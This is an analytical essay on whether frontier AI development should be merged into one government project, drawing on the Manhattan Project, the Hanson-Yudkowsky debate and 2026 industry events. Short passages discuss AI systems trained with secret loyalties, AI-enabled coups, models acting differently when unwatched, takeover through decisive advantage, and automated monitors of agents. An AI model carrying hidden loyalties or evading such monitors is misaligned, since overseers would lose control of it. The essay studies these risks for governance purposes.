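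Researchers can run some of these experiments at the same time, but they have to run others in sequence because each result determines what they try next. The final run also takes 100 days in Berg and Ho's calculation, and a serious fault near the end could set the work back by months. At Hanford, DuPont dealt with an unexpected fault by loading fuel into spare channels, but the fault appeared only after a reactor had started up.

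Automated researchers could shorten some of the sequential steps. An agent can write and check in minutes code that would take a person days, but it still has to wait for a training experiment to finish. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. How much difference they make depends on how quickly people, or the agents themselves, learn to organise research this way.

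Data centres also take a minimum time to build. Epoch AI expects the largest one planned, Meta's Hyperion, to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. Housing all 27 million would take eight sites of that size. A crash programme could perhaps finish some of them months earlier, but it could not have them ready by the end of 2027 unless construction had already begun.

Pooling avoids this delay because the chips are already running, but it can happen only once. After the merger, the project's computing could grow no faster than the supply of new chips, which Epoch AI finds has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The possible gain from pooling is also likely to shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the industry. If their combined share of the world's computing grew by a third each year, it would rise from about 20 to 80 per cent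 within five years. Companies would then have concentrated most of the chips themselves, leaving few for a government to add by pooling.

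## Will advanced AI be built by one project or by many?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, long before AI developers had much money. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky thought one small group might pull far ahead of everybody else, while Hanson expected many contributors to advance more or less together. Neither thought a government crash programme was the likely route.

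### A basement or an economy

In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined a team of programmers who discover new insights, combine them with published research and build an AI in their basement. The AI is clever enough to rewrite its own program, and each version is better at making improvements than the last, so progress keeps speeding up. He guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights into intelligence. If they had needed a thousand, no single team could have found them.

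Yudkowsky compared AI improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process dies out. If k is above 1, improvements multiply until something else limits them. Yudkowsky thought that people using computers to design better computers had never raised k above 1, but that an AI doing its own research might.

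A small lead could then become a large one. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, several countries race to simulate human brains on computers, and the simulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people. A lead of 50 minutes gives the winner's researchers almost a year of thinking time, which they can use to make themselves faster still. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that races become less stable as the competitors' systems take over more of their own development, though he did not expect this future to happen.

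Hanson's real example of a team that had tried something similar was Douglas Engelbart's, which planned in the 1960s to use computers to build better tools, and then to use those tools to build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But its tools never made it extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A team that keeps its discoveries secret loses the improvements that outsiders would have made to them.

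He thought the history of farming and industry supported him. By his account, farming spread about equally by farmers taking new land and by their neighbours copying them. The first industrial regions grew rich, but they needed trading partners. Yudkowsky preferred the example of early humans, who got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy the genetic changes that made humans cleverer. In a 2013 report reprinted in the same book, he explained that the richest country does not get far ahead of the others in this way because a poorer country can grow quickly by importing knowledge.

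Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how easily rivals can copy advances in AI. In 2011 Yudkowsky observed that AI projects mostly wrote their own programs and shared little with one another. Hanson expected them to adopt common standards and trade parts once AI became a real industry, as car makers had done. He accepted one exception, brain simulation. A simulated brain is useless until it is correct enough to do a person's work, so the first team to succeed might suddenly be able to run huge numbers of copies. That would require computing to be cheap by then, which he thought unlikely.

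Both men have been partly right so far. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, one commenter points out that computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky's models had implied. Nobody can train a frontier model in a basement. Developers also describe much of their progress as the sum of many small improvements, as Hanson would have expected. But in 2011 Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, and thought AI mainly needed more such knowledge. Modern models instead learned most of their knowledge from text, using a fairly simple general design, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that the right design matters most.

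### A project both large and single

The Manhattan Project was enormous, but one organisation built the bomb four years before anyone else did. It therefore doesn't fit neatly with either a small group outrunning the world or a technology spreading across many countries. In 2008 Yudkowsky treated it as separate from both, "one country gaining a (temporary?) huge advantage at huge cost". His example of a technology that had spread was computing, which hadn't given any country a supreme military advantage.

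The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* cites the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce against the popular belief that a few brilliant people can produce an invention like the atomic bomb alone. But Yudkowsky could accept that a bomb needs factories full of workers and still believe that a few researchers could write the crucial software. A better objection to him is that frontier AI now needs data centres, much as the bomb needed factories.

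At the 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether government secrecy might concentrate AI in one place. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when governments try to develop AI. He thought AI needed exceptional researchers with the freedom to pursue long-term ideas, rather than many people or computers. Hanson said that a country in a total war would be wise to keep a technology to itself if the technology had strong military uses and few others. The atomic bomb fits this description well. He thought countries usually gain more by sharing in other circumstances, and in 2008 he had warned of "a vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" meant to win technological races.

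Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, expected governments to act anyway. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would very probably nationalise a company that was about to gain an overwhelming lead.

### Lead time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

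In past races to build nuclear weapons and rockets, competitors were months or years apart. If a takeoff lasts days, a project that is a few months ahead will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and be able to copy one another. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

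He was less sure how large the winning project would be. Simulating a brain would take expensive equipment and many kinds of expertise, so it would probably need a large organisation. For ordinary AI software, he could not rule out a small team or even one programmer. He also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. They would have to recognise it in time, though, and a small team would be much harder to spot than a project that needed its own power stations.

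Bostrom discussed the atomic bomb as a partial precedent. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and might have been able to turn this lead into lasting domination, but it did not try. One project could therefore reach superintelligence first without going on to rule the world.

Hanson argued against Bostrom that intelligence consists of many separate skills. To outperform the rest of the world, a project would need better versions of thousands of them, which he thought would take far more innovation than even a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a single blacksmith forging it.

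How far the leading project pulls ahead depends on both its lead time and how quickly rivals copy its methods. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If the rival instead copies the method after one month, the leader has made only ten months' worth.

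### Would the government take control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts an American government project by 2027 or 2028 because he expects researchers, executives and officials to agree that superintelligence is within reach. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he recalls that the Manhattan Project got underway once most of the scientists concerned thought the same of a bomb. He thinks frightening demonstrations, such as an AI breaking into critical computer systems, would help to create this consensus.

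In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner begins his military argument with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones with technology that was better, but not vastly so. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. *Summary of Situational Awareness* adds his concern that American precautions would achieve little if another country stole the trained model. He therefore expected the core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

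The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to one of the demonstrations he had described, but the government left the companies in charge of development. That counts against the idea that a serious incident leads directly to a government takeover, although a worse incident might still lead to one.

In July 2024 Maxwell Tabarrok answered Aschenbrenner in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would improve very quickly and become essential to military competition. But he argued that electricity, steel and computing are also essential, and governments mostly buy these from private industry. States instead protect the last few steps in making weapons. Anyone can learn how to generate electricity, but this does not teach them how to build a B-2 bomber. Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons unusual because governments directly oversee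 so much of their supply chain.

He expected AI models to be like electricity, an input that each user combines with private data and special tools. Some of his evidence came from Aschenbrenner's own essays. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems on a test of real programming work. Devin, a product that gives a model tools and a way to work through a task, solved 14 to 23 per cent. An army could likewise buy an ordinary model and keep only its own additions secret.

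One reader asked what difficult step the American government could stop China from reproducing, since the software around a model seemed too easy to copy. If the model itself is the difficult part, the government has more reason to guard it.

More recent models have strengthened this objection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave selected partners early access to repair their systems. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The count does not show how many the model found, but the timing suggests that AI played a large part in the increase. An attacker could use the same ability without adding much to the model, which makes such a model more like a weapon than electricity is.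 Even so, Anthropic, a private company, chose its first users. So far Tabarrok has been right about who owns AI, although electricity is now a less convincing comparison.

### How concentrated is AI development?

On most of the seven questions about centralisation, AI in late 2026 is much less centralised than the Manhattan Project was in 1944.

| Question | AI development in late 2026 | One project or many? |
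|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The heads of a few American and Chinese companies | Many projects, but few people |
| Who pays? | Investors, lenders and customers | Many |
| Who does the work? | Staff at competing companies, with suppliers in several countries | Many |
| Where? | Offices and data centres in many places | Many |
| Who knows what? | Companies guard their best methods, but employees change jobs and some developers publish their models | Mixed |
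| How many technical routes? | Mostly large neural networks, with competing ways to train and use them | Mixed |
| How many rival projects? | About five large American developers, and several in China | Many |

The American developers with the most computing power for frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Epoch AI compares their models by combining the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

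Some of these changes happened when a developer beat its own model. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 occasions since GPT-4 when the record passed from one developer to another, though that is still a lot. But the index ranks models that outsiders can test, so a developer could be further ahead with a model it has not released.

Open-weight models are also close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure may slightly understate the gap, because the leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take more than six months.

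Chinese developers compete with American ones but have not overtaken them. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so their lag in 2026 was probably near the low end of that range. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after Trinity. A lead of four to seven months is shorter than the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's military argument, although it would matter more if AI began to improve much faster.

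Computing power is more concentrated than one might expect from the number of models. The five American developers used a little under half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from larger cloud companies, which gives those companies some influence over who can train a large model. One of them, Google, sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it.

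Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. But these companies sell to many customers, so the near-monopoly in chips has helped several AI developers grow at once. It would favour a single project only if a supplier, or a government with power over that supplier, gave one developer priority.

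Staff numbers are harder to compare, because companies such as Google do not consistently separate frontier researchers from other employees. OpenAI alone had a few thousand employees in 2025, including people in sales and support. One AI company may therefore have about as many technical staff as the Manhattan Project had scientists. But AI researchers can move between frontier developers and take their knowledge with them.

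### Pressures towards one project

Rising costs could leave fewer developers able to compete. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest training run. The historical median is three. The forecast for 2030 depends on how much investors will spend:

| Scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest training run | Notable models near the largest run |
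|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | $30 billion | 3 |
| Past trends continue | $200 billion | 11 |
| Investment booms | $1 trillion | 56 |

If past trends continue, a developer would need about $20 billion of similar hardware to train a model with a tenth of the leader's computing in the same time. Very few companies could afford this. Yet Epoch AI's forecast with the most expensive hardware also has the most competitors, because it assumes that investors who expect enormous profits will fund many developers. Its low forecast assumes that only one or two developers keep investing after disappointing results. High costs therefore lead to one project when most investors give up and one developer can still raise money, but not by themselves. The table counts models rather than companies, and one company can train several.

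Automated research could have a stronger effect, because a developer with better AI could use it to improve the next model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the leader's advantage would depend on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far the project can continue without outside help. At present developers need chips from Taiwan, electricity from power companies and money from customers. Hanson called the idea that one small group could escape such dependence a "dream of autarky". But if a developer found much better training methods for the chips it already has, it could gain a large lead before it needed more from anyone else.

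A national emergency is the most direct route to a single American project. Forethought expects a government to intervene if a private company reaches AGI first, since the government can watch the company and use far more force. Fear of spying could make the government intervene sooner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but officials who believed it would have a reason to take charge of security.

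The United States has precedents for and against a government takeover of AI companies. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways, which were struggling with wartime traffic, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who wanted to seize AI companies would therefore need a new law or a convincing argument that an existing one applied.

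Other laws could change the number of developers more gradually. Expensive safety requirements could drive out smaller companies, because the largest ones could meet them more easily. Competition law works against consolidation by letting the government challenge mergers between leading developers. However, the Defense Production Act allows officials to approve competitors' agreements to cooperate that competition law might otherwise forbid.

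### Pressures towards many projects

In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be small when information leaks, competitors share standards and they buy from one another. It tends to be large when a few design choices matter most, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. AI development now meets all three conditions for a small gap, since researchers change employers, developers use similar chips and software, and Google and Anthropic do business with each other. Automated research would favour a larger gap, because each success could help a developer achieve the next.

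Customers also keep several developers in business. Many companies do not want to depend on one supplier, and some need a cheap model more than the best one. A developer that falls a few months behind can still earn money and try to catch up. Its investors also have a reason to keep it going or to sell it to another of the leader's rivals.

For the next few years, several American companies under closer government supervision seem more likely than one national project. An emergency, or an AI that greatly speeds up its developer's research, could change this quickly. A single worldwide project is much less likely. Even if the US government merged every American developer, Chinese companies would be only months behind, with their own engineers and data centres.

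## Should AI development be merged into one project?

The American government might try to merge the country's AI developers even if they would not merge voluntarily, so it matters whether one project would be better than several. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare how hard developers would race, how concentrated power would become, and how well developers would protect their secrets under each arrangement. They think nobody should be confident that merging would help, and their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would put too much power in one place. Security depends largely on how China would respond, whereas racing and the concentration of power depend mostly on how Americans organise their own developers.

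### Racing between Western developers

A developer that delays a model for extra safety tests may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that does not. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks, so a leader that ran extra tests for three months would usually lose first place. A merged American project would have only foreign rivals. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, about four times as long, and the project would also have the combined chips of the companies merged into it. If China did not speed up in response, the project could stop for months and still be ahead.

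Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable after AI reaches roughly human ability and before it becomes superintelligent. One argument for merging is therefore that going faster now could make development safer, by creating a lead that would let the project slow down later. The argument fails if the project's leaders refuse to slow down. A government that had set up the project to beat China might find it politically hard to stop just as it neared the goal.

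In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for government regulation and a slower pace across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, and Trump rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that two months later METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before Amodei's appeal, so the finding does not show that he ignored his own advice. But it fits the case for merging, which is that a company will keep accelerating even when its head wants everyone to slow down.

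Merging would not end all rivalry, because teams inside one organisation also compete, as Berkeley and Columbia did over the best way to separate uranium. Separate developers can also compete to be safer. Hadshar and Davidson expect them to look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. There was some sign of this in September 2026. Anthropic planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', and within days Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that AI developers should rely on independent evaluators. But the hacking of Hugging Face had put pressure on all AI developers, so competition may have had little influence on either company.

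Competition of this kind works best for faults that customers notice. A bank will soon drop a model that gives its clients wrong answers, but the bank can't easily tell whether the model would help somebody design a dangerous virus or behave differently when nobody is watching. Competition therefore gives the least protection against the rare disasters that worry people who want a merger.

Regulation could do more, because a rule that delays every developer equally would not make any of them fall behind. The case for merging to prevent a race depends mainly on whether the government can enforce such a rule. By December 2026 the leading companies had agreed to hire auditors, but under a voluntary accord, and no auditor had yet held back a model that its developer wanted to release. If one did, and the company complied, there would be much less reason to merge. But if regulation failed, merging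 would not necessarily be the better choice. Hadshar and Davidson observe that a well-run single project and well-regulated companies both require a competent government, so a country that cannot manage one may not manage the other.

### Who would hold the power?

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to concentrate power in three ways. First, the project would have more resources than any single company, and no rival would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Second, it could keep its most capable models for itself and the government, because it wouldn't face the competition that makes companies offer better products to more people at lower prices. Third, it would be closer to the President, who can give much more attention to one project than to each of five.

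At worst, a small group could use the project to take over the country. The group might train the project's AI systems to serve it secretly while appearing to obey everyone else. If there were several developers, outside experts would have a better chance of discovering this, and a rival developer's systems could help resist the group.

People who favour a government project can reasonably reply that private companies are worse guardians of this kind of power. In a later paper, Forethought considers what would happen if the first developer of AGI pulled so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. Company boards are meant to govern businesses and are untested at governing countries. The chief executive might outwit the board or stop obeying it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to shareholders, who are a small part of the public. Elected governments are at least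 subject to courts, legislatures and voters.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Hadshar and Davidson compare one developer with several that remain close together, while the later paper is about who should own a developer that is already far ahead of the others. Leads in 2026 are short, which favours keeping several developers. If automated research put one company years ahead, keeping it private would no longer preserve competition, and government control would look better.

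A merged project could have rules to limit its power. It might have to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market must sell its products to survive, but a government could drop a rule about sales whenever it became inconvenient. A project with enormous power might also ignore the rule.

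Congress was able to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission, the single powerful body that succeeded the Manhattan Project in peacetime, but the supervisors were not very independent of it. In 1946 Congress gave a joint committee the legal right to know everything the commission did, and the committee became one of the most powerful in Washington. But its members came to share the commission's enthusiasm for nuclear power. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, partly because it was promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate.

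How much concentration of power a person should accept also depends on how dangerous they think AI itself is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals at less than 10 per cent. Suppose merging would remove a tenth of this risk but add three percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Somebody who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent should oppose merging, because it would remove one percentage point of risk and add three. If they put it at 50 per cent, merging would remove five points and add three, so they should favour it.

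### Stopping a single project

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, are far more worried about AI than Hadshar and Davidson are, but they also oppose a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) accept that merging could make it easier to slow or halt American development, since fewer developers would have to agree. They think the project could even switch to designing the technology to enforce a worldwide halt. But they expect it to begin as a race for military superiority, which would leave little time to notice danger.

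They rate four risks under several possible policies. Three of these are directly relevant to merging:

| Policy | People lose control of AI | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | War between great powers | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
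| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They think a merger would reduce misuse because fewer people could obtain dangerous models, but would make war and authoritarian rule more likely without making AI any easier to control. Barnett and Scher therefore want countries to build the legal and technical means to halt AI development, and then use them.

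The Manhattan Project's record supports their doubts. It had almost no rivals inside the United States and a clear chain of command, so its leaders could have stopped it easily. They continued after learning in 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A single authority makes it easier to stop a project, but the people in charge may not want to.

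*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government could make a project more willing to stop, though it takes no position on whether to merge. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Before each stage, the staff would have to show that it was safe to continue. Leaders and technical staff could each call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing a risk would not also measure it.

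Under this plan, bad news would have to reach the board quickly. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, after each large increase in training compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the plan's emergency channel on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

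An employee who disagreed with a decision could start a formal process that had to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Someone else would present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Existing law for government contractors sets a stricter test, a "substantial and specific danger".

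These safeguards would be easier to impose on one project than on five companies. A government could also order the project to spend more on safety without worrying that it would fall behind a domestic rival. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Nobody knows the right share, but a company that doubled its share would have less computing power left for its next model.

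The weakness of merging AI development into one project is that the project would control all the checks on itself. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that it could not, and a later study at Los Alamos agreed. They were right, but everyone who judged the danger worked for the project, and no outside scientist could check their calculations before the Trinity test.

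Outsiders can check AI companies more easily, though not completely. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, the company removed much of the evidence from the published report. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He admitted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify. Competition therefore gives companies a commercial reason for secrecy. A merger would remove that reason, but a project with military aims would have a stronger reason to keep even more secret.

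### Public trust and the uses of AI

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept the need for a large national programme but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and trust those who control it, and that a secret military project would give people good reason to be suspicious. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but they think it lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

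Their other objection is that a project with one purpose would neglect most of what AI can do, for example in schools, hospitals and small businesses. In their view, a country becomes powerful more by using a technology widely than by inventing it. They want the government to train people to use AI, pay for safety research, and support technical approaches that companies neglect. They would also set up local advisers for small businesses, like those who teach American farmers new methods.

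These are good reasons to keep a programme open, but nuclear power is weaker evidence than Chessen and Martell suggest. Its high construction costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also put people off, so removing the association with weapons might not have saved the industry.

The Apollo programme, which Chessen and Martell prefer as a model, is not much closer to AI than the Manhattan Project is. It was public and civilian, but it too had one customer and one central goal. Its openness did not guarantee public support either, since polls through most of the 1960s found that a majority of Americans thought Apollo was not worth its cost. Their proposal is closer to the publicly funded farm research that Mowery and colleagues admired. A government could run such a programme without merging any developers, and Chessen and Martell's argument gives it little reason to merge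 them.

### Would the staff object?

Any large project depends on people who could refuse to work on it. If its leaders planned something terrible, enough resignations might stop them. The Manhattan Project relied on several thousand scientists, and some objected to how it was developing.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. By his own later account, he heard Groves say at dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He persuaded them that their evidence was false, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He left at Christmas, apparently the only scientist to leave the project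 on moral grounds. He later recalled that others shared his doubts but stayed, most often because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

Seven scientists stayed on the project and tried to change the government's policy through the Franck Report. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives from many countries. James Franck, the group's chairman, took it to Washington in June 1945 but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with an aide. A few days later, a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

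In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter, and 69 others in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the full terms. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. By the time it reached Stimson's office, the Army had ordered the attack, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition.

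The scientists also disagreed about how to use the bomb. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them that July, 15 per cent wanted to use it in the most effective military way. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use, which could have included an attack on a city.

The protests failed partly because they came late. By the summer of 1945 the plants were running and the Army controlled the bombs, so it could use them without the protesters' help. Workers had more influence when the project still needed them. In 1943 physicists' objections helped keep Los Alamos civilian, and Groves restored much of the lost overtime at Hanford because workers were leaving. A similar refusal over the bomb's use would have required thousands of people to know its purpose, agree about it and act together, which compartmentalisation made almost impossible.

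AI researchers are in a stronger position than the Manhattan Project's scientists were. They know what they are building, and they can usually find work with a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within days. Rotblat could not explain to his friends why he left the Manhattan Project, but when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports.

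But staff do not always use this influence to promote caution. At OpenAI, they defeated the board meant to oversee the company. Even so, a merger would take away much of their power, because researchers who objected to the project would have no other frontier developer in the country to join. Military secrecy could also stop them from explaining their objections to the public.

Automation could weaken the staff further, with or without a merger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that people who seize or abuse power have always needed others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a few leaders would no longer need these people's cooperation. The paper therefore recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that outsiders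 check the systems for secret loyalties.

Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. Anthropic estimated from its internal records that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without any human involvement. The number of agents is not a measure of how many employees they could replace, since one engineer may run dozens at once.

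For now, partial automation may even give the remaining staff more influence. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude was producing code faster than people could review it. When one task holds up all the others, losing someone who can do it sets back the whole project. But there may be only a few such people, and a project's leaders would find it easier to win over or replace a few dozen than several thousand.

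Supervision of the agents is also becoming automatic. A monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 records a week, of which people saw roughly 50. No company could check a billion decisions by hand, and the monitors may stop actions that a tired employee would miss. But they catch only what their designers set them to look for. Leaders who misused a project could also change its monitors, whereas employees can decide for themselves what to refuse.

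### Several regulated developers

Governments could take a middle course between a free market and a new Manhattan Project by leaving several developers in business and requiring each to get approval before training a significantly more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson suggest further rules to prevent the leader from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best one. It might also have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with no more than a tenth of the computing power used for its best, after adjusting for more efficient methods.

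These rules would preserve competition, but a developer would gain less from being first. Selling trained model files would also make theft easier, because more organisations would hold copies of powerful models. The government could limit sales to approved companies with good security, but it would then be deciding which companies could compete.

AI development could also be merged only in part. One project would do the largest training runs and test the models for safety. Private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses and compete to sell them, much as rival suppliers can sell electricity from a shared grid. Customers would keep some choice, and a single body could decide when to slow down. But whoever ran the project would still control the most capable models before anyone else saw them, so this arrangement would spread the benefits of AI more than it would limit power.

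There is no economic need to merge AI development into one project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still make a profit. Paying for similar training twice would be wasteful, but competition may produce enough new ideas to make up for this.

### An international project

A merged project could also belong to several countries, so that no single government controlled it. Forethought's model is Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its allies created in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted partners because it hoped to win support from developing countries during the Cold War and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly.

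According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes in Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent later. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win support from at least some European members, although on certain subjects 8.5 per cent was enough after 60 days without agreement. Most decisions were unanimous. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

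Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this plan to AI. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project on their territory and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, but it should also give the project a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

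| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which would have no votes | 23% |

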